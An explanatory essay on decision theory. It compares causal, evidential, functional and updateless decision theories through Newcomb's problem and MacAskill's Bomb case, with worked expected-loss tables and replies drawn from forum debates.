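# Should a decision theory ever recommend certain death? Bomb and related Newcomb problems

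## Predictors, acts and policies

Decision theory is the study of how a person should choose when the outcome depends partly on facts she does not know or cannot control. In some of its thought experiments, a predictor forecasts a person's choice and arranges the situation according to the forecast. The predictor rewards people for being disposed to do something that is certain to kill them when the time comes. Can it be rational to do what you know will kill you because it is advantageous to be the sort of person who would do it?

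The proposed answers come from an older debate about a milder puzzle, in which the stake is money in a box and nobody dies. That debate relies on the notion of expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For an agent who cares only about money, and values every dollar equally, a ticket with a one-in-ten chance of $500 is worth $50, so the agent prefers it to $40 in hand. Death also has a utility, which is very low but finite. All the theories below recommend maximising expected utility, but they differ over which probabilities to use in the average.

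### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick first published the puzzle in a 1969 paper. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use this version in *Functional Decision Theory*. An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only B ("one-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put $1,000,000 in B if she predicted one-boxing, and otherwise left it empty. The predictor has since gone, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box. The predictor's error rate, the probability that she is wrong about the agent, is 1%.

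Under evidential decision theory (EDT) the agent chooses the act that, taken as evidence, gives the highest expected utility. She weights each state of the world by its probability given that she performs the act, written P(state | act). One-boxing is strong evidence that box B is full, and two-boxing is strong evidence that it is empty:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

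So she takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly give the evidential value of one-boxing as $999,000.) She would do the same with a much less accurate predictor, because with these prizes one-boxing has the higher evidential value whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

Under causal decision theory (CDT) the agent chooses the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility. Her choice has no effect on the contents of box B, so she gives a full box the same probability, *p*, whichever act she is considering:

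- One-boxing: *p* × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of *p*, regardless of the predictor's accuracy. But a good predictor will have foreseen this reasoning, so an agent who follows it usually receives $1,000.

It is hard to settle the matter with a neutral rule. The case for two-boxing seems to rest on dominance: whatever box B contains, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. Dominance reasoning is safe only if the states are independent of the acts. A student misuses it if she skips revision on the grounds that she will be better rested whether she passes or fails, since revision affects her chance of passing. Schwarz, in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, observes that it is not obvious whether this independence should be probabilistic or causal. In Newcomb's problem the contents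 of box B are causally independent of the choice but strongly correlated with it, so the dominance argument assumes that causal independence is enough.

### Depending on a procedure

EDT also gives an awkward verdict in a case that Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Brian Skyrms. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them fatal lung cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. With cancer in place of the empty box, the evidential expected values are the same as before, $990,000 for abstaining and $11,000 for smoking. The EDT agent therefore abstains, even though abstaining doesn't protect her from cancer, while the CDT agent smokes.

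Yudkowsky and Soares, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted a single rule that recommends smoking in this case and one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. (They recommend that philosophers drop the smoking example, because an agent can only be in this position if she is unsure of her own desires, which is odd.) Under their proposal, functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or modelled. They treat the agent as carrying out a fixed mathematical function, which takes in her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. For Newcomb's problem, they assume that the predictor bases the forecast on a representation of the agent, perhaps a mental model, notes or a computer simulation. The agent then compares what the world would be like if the function returned different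 acts.

The relevant relation is subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of each subjunctively depends on that function. Their example is two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. If both work properly, both display 7336, and anyone who sees one display can infer the other, though no signal passes between them. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. For example, if a calculator in Paris had displayed a different number, a scribe copying its display would have written that number instead. A shared colour does not create subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

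In Newcomb's problem the forecast depends subjunctively on the agent's procedure. If she supposes that the procedure returns "one box", she gives the box a 99% chance of being full, and if she supposes that it returns "two boxes", she gives it a 1% chance. The expected values are again $990,000 and $11,000, so she one-boxes. The lesion contains no model of anybody, so supposing a different output doesn't change her risk of cancer, and she smokes. She doesn't need to believe in backward causation in either case. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) use the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action" for the idea that the agent evaluates the output of a decision function rather than a physical act.

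A good track record does not by itself establish this kind of dependence. Levinstein and Soares describe a predictor who looks only at eye colour, in a population where 99% of blue-eyed people two-box. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows the predictor's method will take both boxes, because a different decision procedure would not have changed her eye colour. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that most ways of predicting a choice involve nothing like running the chooser's algorithm. The predictor might know only where the agent comes from, and that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box, or might have seen how she acted in the past. MacAskill concludes that FDT would recommend two-boxing in most Newcomb problems, even though the appeal of one-boxing was the reason for wanting the theory.

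That is a serious complaint against FDT as a general theory of Newcomb's problem. It matters less when a case specifies that the predictor simulated the agent, though even then MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't and omits it whenever ours does. The calculator could be running our algorithm in a different notation or a different algorithm in our notation, and which it is seems to depend on how one reads the display.

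### Choosing a whole policy

Updateless decision theory (UDT) expresses more clearly the idea that matters for the fatal cases. It goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this work first appeared. Dai asked what the decision algorithm of an AI with access to its own source code should return on a given input. He answered that it should return whatever makes all the programs that contain or mirror the algorithm run in the way the AI most prefers. The algorithm does not explicitly update on its input. It may ignore a possible world only when nothing in that world depends on what it returns for that input, so it may not ignore a world merely because the input rules that world out.

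LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, the forum's reference entry, puts the rule in terms of policies. A policy is a rule that says what to do in each situation the agent might observe. The prior is the set of probabilities that hold before she observes which situation she is in. UDT tells her to follow the policy that has the highest expected utility by the prior, whatever she has since observed. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes this out for a policy *f*:

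EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*)

The sum runs over possible histories *E*, where M(*f*, *E*) is the probability of *E* if the agent implements *f*, and U(*E*) is the utility of *E*. The agent calculates the best policy, *f*\*, before any input arrives. When she observes *X*, she does *f*\*(*X*) without calculating expected utilities again.

Dai's first version had the agent choose one act at a time, and a small example on the same LessWrong page shows why he moved to whole policies. An experimenter flips a coin, shows it to the agent and offers her $10 or $20. The experimenter also simulates what she would have taken had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two answers differ. Taking $20 on both sides therefore earns $20, taking $10 on both earns $10, and a mixed policy earns nothing. An agent who optimises only her response to heads has to guess her response to tails.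 If she expects to take $10 on tails, she will take $10 on heads too, and miss the $20 she could have had. An agent who chooses among all four policies will take $20 on both sides.

Choosing in this way is policy-level reasoning. The agent finds the policy with the best expected result under the prior and does the act it prescribes. In act-level reasoning, she does the act that is best given everything she now knows. Standard CDT and EDT are both act-level theories. FDT is close to UDT. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote FDT's formulas in terms of acts, but say in a footnote that they prefer a version that ranges over policies, and that the difference does not affect the cases in their paper.

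Nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason from the impossible suppositions that FDT and UDT require. A mathematical function's output is necessary, so an agent whose procedure returns "one box" is supposing something as impossible as 6288 + 1048 = 3159 when she asks what would happen if it returned "two boxes". Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the problem, and describe working out from observation what depends subjunctively on what as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, points out that in ordinary mathematics everything follows from a falsehood, so if FDT recommended two-boxing, box B would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. He wonders why the agent should not simply suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which could be true or false. Most cases with a predictor do not require a solution, because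 the case description gives the probability of each forecast given each policy, which is what the calculation needs. If the predictor errs 1% of the time about one-boxers and 1% of the time about two-boxers, the agent can compare the policies without a theory of impossible suppositions. The problem matters when a case leaves the link between agent and predictor vague, because there is then no agreed way to assign these probabilities.

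### Which correlations count, and when to evaluate

Discussions of Newcomb's problem often conflate two questions. The first, about correlation, is what else an agent should imagine changing when she imagines choosing differently. The CDT agent imagines changes only in what her act causes, the EDT agent in everything her act is evidence about, and the FDT agent in whatever depends on the output of her procedure. The second, about timing, is whether she should evaluate her options with the beliefs she holds after looking at her situation or with the prior.

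| Theory | What the agent imagines changing with her choice | Role of what she has observed |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Effects of the act | She updates on it, then evaluates |
| EDT | Everything the act is evidence about | She updates on it, then evaluates |
| FDT | Everything that depends on her procedure's output | It picks out which output she is choosing |
| UDT | Everything that goes with the policy | It picks out which part of the policy to carry out |

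In the standard Newcomb problem, the question of timing is easy to miss because box B is opaque and the agent observes nothing about its contents before she chooses. A change of timing is enough to reverse what both causal and evidential decision theory recommend. If a causal decision theorist is offered a binding commitment to one-box before the predictor makes the forecast, she accepts at once, as Yudkowsky and Soares note, because the commitment would cause the predictor to expect one-boxing and so very probably to fill box B. She does this without giving up any of her views about causation. If an evidential decision theorist sees that box B is full before she chooses, her act is no longer evidence about its contents. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,001,000 to her, against $1,000,000 for box B alone, so she two-boxes, as the causal theorist does.

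*Operationalizing FDT*, a post on the Alignment Forum, separates the same two choices within FDT. A formal version must specify how the agent supposes a different output and whether she "forgets" observations downstream of that output. EDT is the combination that keeps every correlation and forgets nothing. Without some further commitment, only agents that forget will pay a driver for a rescue that has already happened.

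The verdict in the fatal cases depends mostly on whether a policy is evaluated before or after the agent learns what the predictor did, because this determines how much a rare disaster counts. Suppose that a policy exposes her to a loss worth $1,000,000 only if a predictor with a 1% error rate gets her wrong. By her prior, the expected loss is $10,000, so the policy is good if it brings in more than that on average. Once she can see that the predictor did get her wrong, carrying out the policy costs the full $1,000,000, and whatever it earns when the predictor is right goes to versions of her that do not exist. Lowering the error rate makes the policy look better beforehand but does not help an agent who is already facing the error. In MacAskill's case Bomb, the agent can see the bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. He argues that CDT and EDT, which disagree about Newcomb's boxes,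 both recommend paying to avoid the bomb, while FDT recommends taking it.

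## Bomb: burning to death to save $100

MacAskill published Bomb in 2019, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, as a counterexample to FDT. The agent faces two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Left holds a live bomb. If she takes Left, she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100.

A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of the agent to decide what to put in Left. If the simulated agent chose Right, the predictor put a bomb in Left, and if it chose Left, she put nothing there. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. She wrote a note saying that she had predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and has a happy life. She knows that she will never meet another agent or face another situation in which somebody has predicted her choice.

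Most of these details rule out ordinary reasons for taking Left. The boxes are open, so the agent can see the bomb. Nobody else is alive, so she has no reputation to protect and no example to set, and no later predictor will treat her better for having taken Left. The only remaining reason to take Left is the link between her choice and the predictor's earlier forecast.

Charging the agent $100 is odd because she has nobody to pay. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replaces the fee with a glitter bomb in Right that takes hours to clean up. Dollars make the arithmetic easier, though, so the $100 can stay as a stand-in for any nuisance she would once have paid $100 to avoid.

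### What each theory recommends

Let D be the loss from burning to death, in dollars. A CDT agent reasons that the bomb is already in Left and that nothing she does now will remove it. She would lose D by taking Left and $100 by taking Right, so she takes Right.

An EDT agent reaches the same answer. She has seen the bomb, so its probability is 1 whichever box she takes. If the boxes had been closed, taking Left would have been excellent evidence that Left was empty, and her expected loss from taking it would have been 10⁻²⁴ × D.

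An FDT agent asks what the world would be like if her decision procedure returned "Left" in this situation. The simulation ran the same procedure, so it would have returned "Left" too, and the predictor would have put no bomb in Left unless the prediction was wrong. The expected loss is again 10⁻²⁴ × D. If the procedure returned "Right", the predictor would almost certainly have planted the bomb, and the agent would pay $100. She therefore takes Left, provided that D is below about 10²⁶ dollars. She believes that the bomb she sees is real and knows that she is about to burn, but she uses the sight of it only to identify which output she is choosing, and still includes the worlds in which Left is empty in her calculation.

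MacAskill finds this much more implausible than the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT. But one commenter on his post reported an intuition in favour of Left, because an agent should choose for everybody like her who might face the boxes.

### What each policy costs

A policy has to cover both things the agent might see, a bomb in Left or an empty Left. Assume that the predictor forecasts how the agent would respond to a bomb. (MacAskill's wording leaves room for other readings, and some of them change the verdict.) If the error rate is *e*, the four possible policies have these expected losses:

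| If Left holds a bomb | If Left is empty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | Take Left | *e* × D |
| Take Right | Take Left | (1 − *e*) × $100 |
| Take Left | Take Right | *e* × D + (1 − *e*) × $100 |
| Take Right | Take Right | $100 |

An agent who would respond to a bomb by taking Left finds one only when the predictor errs, and then she dies. An agent who would respond by taking Right finds one except when the predictor errs, and then she pays $100. Paying to avoid an empty box is pointless, so the serious candidates are "Left even if there is a bomb" and "Right if there is a bomb, otherwise Left". They are equally good when *e* × D = (1 − *e*) × $100, which gives a break-even error rate of

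*e* = 100 / (D + 100)

Suppose, as an illustration, that D is $10 million. The break-even error rate is then one in 100,001.

| Error rate | Left even if there is a bomb | Right if there is a bomb, otherwise Left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $99 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $99.99 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 | just under $100 |
| 1 in a trillion trillion | a tiny fraction of a cent | just under $100 |

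With a predictor who errs 1% of the time, like the one in Newcomb's problem, even policy-level reasoning recommends Right, by a factor of about a thousand. So FDT and UDT recommend burning to death only when the predictor is accurate enough to make the risk of death worth taking to save $100.

At MacAskill's error rate, the comparison instead strongly favors Left. If a trillion trillion agents each face the predictor once and all follow "Left even if there is a bomb", about one of them burns to death and the others pay nothing. The total cost, counting the death, is about $10 million. If they all follow "Right if there is a bomb, otherwise Left", nobody dies and they pay about $10²⁶ in total.

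One commenter on MacAskill's post suspected that the horror of the example distorts people's judgement. The commenter thought most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 and carried a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death, and that this refusal has nothing to do with FDT. The commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and raising the error rate. Always taking Left then loses less on average than avoiding the fine, as long as the predictor errs less than once in 11 times. At an error rate of 1%, the average losses are $10 and $99. An FDT agent who sees the fine in Left will still take Left, and lose $1,000 when she could have lost $100.

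This looks much less mad than burning to death, so horror probably explains part of the reaction to Bomb. But the agent still knowingly throws away $900, and anyone who objects to Left on principle should object here too.

### If no sum of money compensates for death

Some people will refuse to put a price on death at all. Whether this affects the calculation depends on what they mean.

A person might mean that no payment would persuade her to accept certain death. Her loss from dying can still be finite if there is a limit to how much good money can do her. Suppose that losing $100 lowers her utility by one unit, gaining all the money in the world would raise it by a million, and dying would lower it by ten billion. No payment could then make up for dying. But a one in a trillion trillion chance of dying lowers her expected utility by only 10⁻¹⁴ units, far less than the one unit she loses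 by paying for Right. Policy-level reasoning still recommends Left for her, as it would at any error rate below about one in ten billion.

Or she might mean that no amount of money compensates for any chance of death. D is then infinite, so *e* × D is infinite for any error rate above zero. Policy-level reasoning then recommends Right, as CDT and EDT do, so Bomb is not a counterexample to FDT for an agent with these values.

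Hardly anyone places infinite value on their own life. People cross busy roads to buy milk, though this is far more likely to kill them than the predictor is to err. Infinite values also prevent expected value from ranking the options, because every option carries some risk of death and so has an infinite expected loss. An agent who instead minimised her risk of death first, and considered everything else only to break ties, would have to give up every other good in her life to remove a risk of one in a trillion trillion.

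Defenders of FDT gain little by objecting that no amount of money is worth dying for. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* points out that a reader who rejects the trade can replace the bomb with a less terrible outcome. Whatever the agent's preferences, FDT will in some version of the case recommend an outcome that is plainly worse for her in the situation she faces.

### "Take Left unless there is a bomb"

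One compromise is to take Left when it is empty and Right when Left contains the bomb. A LessWrong reader suggested this in 2026, asking why a supporter of FDT could not adopt the rule "Take left, unless you see evidence that Omega put the bomb there" (Omega is the forum's usual name for a predictor).

That rule is "Right if there is a bomb, otherwise Left", which costs almost exactly $100. The predictor works out that the agent would take Right if she saw a bomb, so it plants one. She sees it, takes Right and pays. An agent who has this exception therefore needs it in all but one of a trillion trillion cases, even though it looks like a safeguard for a rare event.

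She also cannot limit the exception to the predictor's mistakes. Suppose she resolves to take Right when the predictor has planted a bomb by mistake, and Left otherwise. A bomb is a mistake only if she would respond to it by taking Left. Since she would take Right, the forecast was correct. Intending to take Left and then losing her nerve doesn't help either. If the predictor forecasts what she will do rather than what she intends, a forecast of Right would again be correct.

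The compromise works if the predictor forecasts how the agent would respond to an empty box, and the reader may well have pictured the case that way. On the reading that is a problem for FDT, however, no policy both keeps the box empty nearly always and lets the agent avoid the bomb when there is one.

### The objection from Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill does not rest his case on the reader's reaction alone. He appeals to a principle that he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, and his argument can be set out in steps:

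1. An agent who is certain which state of the world she is in, and certain how much utility each act would yield, should take the act that yields the most. (Guaranteed Payoffs)
2. The agent in Bomb is certain that taking Left will burn her to death and that taking Right will cost her $100.
3. Burning to death yields less utility than losing $100.
4. So the agent should take Right.
5. FDT recommends Left.
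6. So FDT makes a false recommendation, and is not the correct theory of rational choice.

MacAskill supports the principle by arguing that expected utility theory is not needed when nothing is uncertain, since the agent can just compare the outcomes and pick the better one. He thinks any plausible decision theory must allow for this.

The agent's certainty is open to challenge. Many people who think of beliefs as probabilities hold that a careful reasoner never gives probability 1 to a claim about the physical world, since no later evidence could then change her mind. MacAskill replies that an agent does give probability 1 to any proposition that is part of her evidence, so the objection depends on what counts as evidence. He adds that a very similar principle could use approximate certainty instead. With D at $10 million, an agent who is 99.9% sure of the bomb expects to lose $9,990,000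 by taking Left, far more than the $100 she would save.

However, an agent who is firmly disposed to take Left should be very surprised to see a bomb. Hallucinations, hoaxes and false stories about predictors are surely more common than one in a trillion trillion. If she is hallucinating, Left may be safe. But one commenter thought it more likely that the predictor is less reliable than claimed, in which case the bomb is real, and concluded that she should take Right.

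A less extraordinary predictor removes the difficulty. If the predictor errs once in a million times, and the agent sees a bomb that isn't there once in a billion times, then when an agent with the policy of taking Left sees a bomb, it is real about 99.9% of the time. Yet with D at $10 million, her policy is still better beforehand, since it loses about $10 on average and the alternative loses almost $100. So MacAskill is right that the objection doesn't require complete certainty, and it doesn't require astronomical odds either.

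Supporters of FDT reject the principle itself. Abram Demski, a researcher who defends updateless theories and who commented on MacAskill's draft, thinks that a choice should be judged by its expected utility under the prior that defines the problem. He points out that Bomb could not be described without some uncertainty in that prior. If the predictor were perfect, an agent who would take Left could never find a bomb there, and it would make no sense to ask what she should do about it. She can find one only because the predictor sometimes errs, which it does very rarely. Demski therefore doesn't find FDT's recommendation strange, since the case itself stipulates that agents who take Left almost never meet the bomb.

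Demski also compares Bomb with a problem that has the same outcomes but no predictor, in which a bomb has rolled into Left by accident. CDT and EDT agents see the same decision as before. An FDT agent sees a different one, because nothing about the bomb now depends on her decision procedure, so she pays the $100, as they do. She therefore violates Guaranteed Payoffs only when the likelihood of a situation arising depends on how she would respond to it.

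This makes the violation less arbitrary, though it doesn't show that it is justified. Guaranteed Payoffs applies act-level reasoning to an agent who knows everything relevant, so someone who has already given up act-level reasoning will not feel bound by it. But the principle does not mention causation, and one-boxers who follow EDT can accept it as readily as two-boxers who follow CDT, so FDT has to reject something both sides of the older debate shared. Several commenters replied that the principle also forbids paying a rescuer after reaching safety, and some of them counted that against the principle.

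### A good gamble that was lost

Demski compares the objection to the complaint of a gambler who accepted excellent odds and lost. A bet with a one in a trillion trillion chance of losing is a good bet, even if it loses. Vaniver, a commenter who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the same point about passengers whose plane crashes. It would be absurd to call them morons for boarding, since they should be judged by what they knew at the time. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, a 2021 LessWrong post, quotes Vaniver's comparison and adds that agents who take Left keep both their lives and their $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion encounters.

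This is correct as a point about hindsight. A bad outcome does not prove that a choice was bad, so the fact that taking Left kills one agent in a trillion trillion is not by itself an argument against it.

But MacAskill's complaint is about a later moment. The gambler who has staked his money and the passenger who is already on the plane can't change the result, whereas the agent in Bomb learns that she has been unlucky before she chooses, and she can still take Right. A passenger in a falling plane who had a parachute would use it, even if flying had been a sensible decision.

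The case is very different if the boxes are closed and the agent must choose before anybody opens them. An EDT agent then takes Left, and so does a CDT agent who thinks a bomb is sufficiently unlikely (less likely than one in 100,000 if D is $10 million). If the box turns out to hold a bomb, nearly everyone will call it terrible luck. When the boxes are open, the agent learns whether there is a bomb before choosing and can act on that information.

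Defenders of Left reply that the odds of avoiding the bomb are good only for agents who would take Left even if they saw one. An agent who would escape when she saw a bomb nearly always sees one. Critics can grant this. They will say that it was a reason to be the sort of agent who takes Left while that could still have kept the bomb out of the box, but that it gives her no reason to set fire to herself now. The examples of the gambler and the plane crash cannot settle this disagreement, because in both the bad news comes too late for anyone to act on it. A closer comparison would need a gambler who has lost and can still walk away without paying.

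### "No benefit"

Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, revived the objection in his June 2026 post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. He asks whether you should light yourself on fire for no benefit. Supporters of FDT had told him that this wording was unfair, since there is a benefit in having a decision procedure that takes Left. He answers that the agent in Bomb knows, when she takes Left, that she will gain nothing by it. He thinks the rarity of the case is irrelevant.

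Adelstein is right that the rarity of a situation doesn't excuse a false recommendation if the theory is meant to cover what is rational in every possible situation. Nor do long odds normally override what a person can see. Lottery tickets are usually a poor investment, but someone who has already seen the winning numbers should buy the ticket with those numbers. Demski, however, uses rarity as the weight that burning gets when the agent compares whole policies, and that weight is so small that the comparison favours Left. To answer him, Adelstein has to show that the agent should stop using that weight once she has seen the bomb.

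A reader on LessWrong charged Adelstein with assuming CDT. The reader argued that appealing to what the agent can gain "at this point" would equally support taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where the contents are also fixed. The charge is too broad, because an EDT agent agrees with Adelstein about the bomb without accepting CDT. She takes one box in Newcomb's problem, where she cannot see what box B contains, and takes Right in Bomb, where she can see everything. Adelstein does assume that an agent should evaluate her acts after taking account of what she has observed, which FDT denies.

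Adelstein and Heighn had already reached this point in an earlier exchange. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, Adelstein describes a theory of rationality as an account of what it is wise to do in a particular situation. Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3* (omnizoid is Adelstein's name on LessWrong), replies that decision theories are about what kind of agent to be. If Heighn is right, the calculation of policies justifies taking Left, but if Adelstein is right, it doesn't show whether taking Left is wise in that situation.

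*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, which appeared nine days after Adelstein's post, tries to break the deadlock by dropping the claim that taking Left is rational. It proposes a general commitment, made now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to beforehand. An agent who has made this commitment and then meets the bomb works out that her earlier self would have chosen Left, because committing to Right would almost certainly have meant hours of cleaning, and Left carried a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death. She is terrified and regrets her bad luck, but takes Left out of loyalty to her earlier self. The post leaves open whether a real person could go through with it. Its author prefers a different defence of Left and thinks this one ultimately fails.

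Described in this way, the choice is at least recognisable, since people do sometimes keep promises that harm them terribly. But a CDT agent has a reason to commit herself to Left only if she does so early enough to influence the forecast. If the predictor died before she made the commitment, then by her own standards she has bound herself to burn for nothing. The post replies that practically nobody has had their earlier self predicted in enough detail for this to matter. That may be true of its readers, but a predictor did simulate the agent in Bomb, long ago and almost without error.

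## What the description of Bomb leaves open

An act-level reasoner who can see the bomb needs to know very little about the predictor, but a policy-level reasoner needs to know much more, because the result of each policy depends on how the predictor would have responded to agents who follow it. In his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski asks anyone who states a decision problem to have in mind a specific way of putting agents into it, which he calls the construction.

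MacAskill says that the predictor ran a simulation and almost never fails, but he doesn't say what the simulated agent saw, or whether the failure rate holds for the few agents who would take Left. Whether FDT recommends Left or Right depends on these details.

### What the simulated agent saw

The calculations so far assume that the predictor forecasts how the agent would respond to a bomb. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on MacAskill's post that the example is "a bit underdefined", because the predictor both forecasts the agent's choice and tells her the forecast.

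A simulated agent has to be looking at something when it chooses. If it sees a bomb in Left, the earlier figures hold. If it sees an empty Left, one of them changes. With *e* for the error rate and D for the loss from burning to death, the expected losses are:

| Policy | Simulated agent sees a bomb | Simulated agent sees an empty Left |
|---|---|---|
| Left even if there is a bomb | *e* × D | *e* × D |
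| Right if there is a bomb, otherwise Left | (1 − *e*) × $100 | *e* × $100 |

If the simulation contains an empty Left box, an agent who would take an empty Left but avoid a bomb nearly always finds Left empty and pays nothing. If the predictor errs, she finds a bomb, takes Right and pays $100. Whatever the error rate, paying $100 is better than burning, so FDT and UDT recommend Right to an agent who sees a bomb. A commenter on MacAskill's post pointed this out and concluded that UDT has no problem on this reading.

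The verdict is also Right if the simulated agent saw closed boxes. The forecast then depends on what she chooses when she can't see inside them. She can take Left in that case and Right when she sees a bomb, because her response to seeing a bomb doesn't affect whether she faces one.

The predictor might instead try to forecast what the agent will really do in the situation she ends up facing. Another commenter noticed that this is circular, because what the agent sees depends on the forecast and the forecast depends on what she sees. The predictor can at best look for a forecast that will come true. If the agent would take Left whatever she saw, only a forecast of Left will come true. If she avoids bombs and takes empty boxes, either forecast will. She takes Right if the predictor forecasts Right and plants a bomb, and she takes Left if the predictor forecasts Left and plants nothing. MacAskill's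 description doesn't settle which of these forecasts the predictor would choose. If the predictor plants the bomb with probability *q*, avoiding bombs costs the agent *q* × $100 on average. With D at $10 million and MacAskill's error rate, this is still worse than taking Left regardless, unless *q* is below 10⁻¹⁹.

There could also be a contrary agent, who takes Left if it holds a bomb and Right if Left is empty, so that either prediction about her will be wrong. A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a LessWrong post from August 2025, used a similar agent, who does the opposite of whatever the predictor's note says, and concluded that a predictor who always leaves a truthful note can't have such a low error rate for every possible agent.

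Bomb*, the July 2026 rewrite with a glitter bomb in Right, removes the ambiguity. The predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left, and errs once in a trillion trillion times in that situation. The author leaves out the simulation as unnecessary, and there is no note. FDT clearly recommends Left in this version. MacAskill probably had this kind of prediction in mind, since his explanation of why FDT takes Left assumes that the simulated agent does the same as the real agent who sees the bomb.

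### Whether the agent is the simulation

If the simulated agent sees a bomb too, the agent in front of the boxes may wonder whether she is the simulated one. Armstrong thinks that she almost certainly is, and that she should therefore take Left. A simulated agent who takes Left burns nobody and causes the predictor to leave the Left box empty for the real agent.

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* develops the idea with a case called Identical Rooms. Omega flips a fair coin and puts a person to sleep in one of two identical rooms, depending on the result. She wakes up unable to tell which room she is in, and may take or leave a box. The box holds $10,000 if the coin fell heads and a $100 fine if it fell tails. Taking it has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so she should take it. Asking what she should do if the coin fell tails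 is pointless, because she can't know that it did. The post argues that MacAskill makes the same mistake when he writes that the agent in Bomb takes Left in the full knowledge that she will burn. If the agent might be the simulation, she does not know that she will burn, and Guaranteed Payoffs does not apply to her.

But the odds in Identical Rooms are even whatever the person is like, while in Bomb they depend on the agent's disposition. Assume that the predictor runs one simulation, that the simulated agent is conscious, and that it sees a bomb. An agent can then work out how likely she is to be simulated by counting how many simulated and real agents, on average, see what she sees:

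| What she would do on seeing a bomb | Simulated agents who see one | Real agents who see one | Probability that she is simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | 1 | *e* | 1 / (1 + *e*), almost 1 |
| Take Right | 1 | 1 − *e* | 1 / (2 − *e*), about 1/2 |

(Some people prefer to start from the probability of each possible world and divide it equally among the agents in that world who see a bomb. The results are 1 − *e*/2 and 1/2 + *e*/2, which are practically the same.)

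So Armstrong is right about an agent who would take Left, but an agent who would take Right has only an even chance of being simulated.

This matters if the agent reasons causally. Suppose she follows CDT, cares only about what happens to the real person, and D is $10 million. If she is the simulation, her choice determines whether the predictor plants a bomb, but it doesn't affect how the real agent later responds to one, so she treats that response as fixed.

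If she is disposed to take Right, she has about a 50% chance of being real, so taking Left has an expected loss of about $5 million. Taking Right costs $100, whether she pays it herself or causes the real agent to pay it, so she takes Right.

If she is disposed to take Left, she is almost certainly simulated, and taking Left almost certainly leaves the box empty for the real agent. If she took Right, the predictor would plant a bomb, and the real agent, who has the same disposition, would still take Left and burn. The expected loss from taking Right is therefore nearly $10 million, so she takes Left.

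An agent who is confident of her disposition has reason to act on it, whichever it is. If she doesn't know which disposition she has, she should take Left if she thinks there is more than about a one-in-three chance that she is disposed to take Left. The threshold is below one half because she would lose about twice as much by wrongly taking Right as by wrongly taking Left. This reasoning gives an agent who is firmly disposed to take Right no reason to change, although her prospects beforehand would have been much better with the other disposition. She can count that as a reason only if she compares whole policies, and if she is willing to do that, she doesn't need to wonder whether she is simulated.

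A selfish agent will take Right even if she is almost certain that she is simulated. The commenter who distinguished between a simulated bomb and a simulated empty box imagines her reasoning. If she is the simulation, she will cease to exist as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, Left will burn her. So Right is better for her if there is any chance that she is real.

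UDT cannot take account of this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to histories of the world, whereas her preferences depend on which person in a history is her. Philosophers call a history that marks one person as "me" a centred history. The commenter argues that UDT, by leaving this out, in effect forces an agent to be altruistic towards her copies. This is a problem if the theory is meant for human beings, who plausibly care specially about themselves. The commenter doesn't see it as a problem when using UDT to think about how an AI should decide, because it would make little sense to build an AI with these selfish values.

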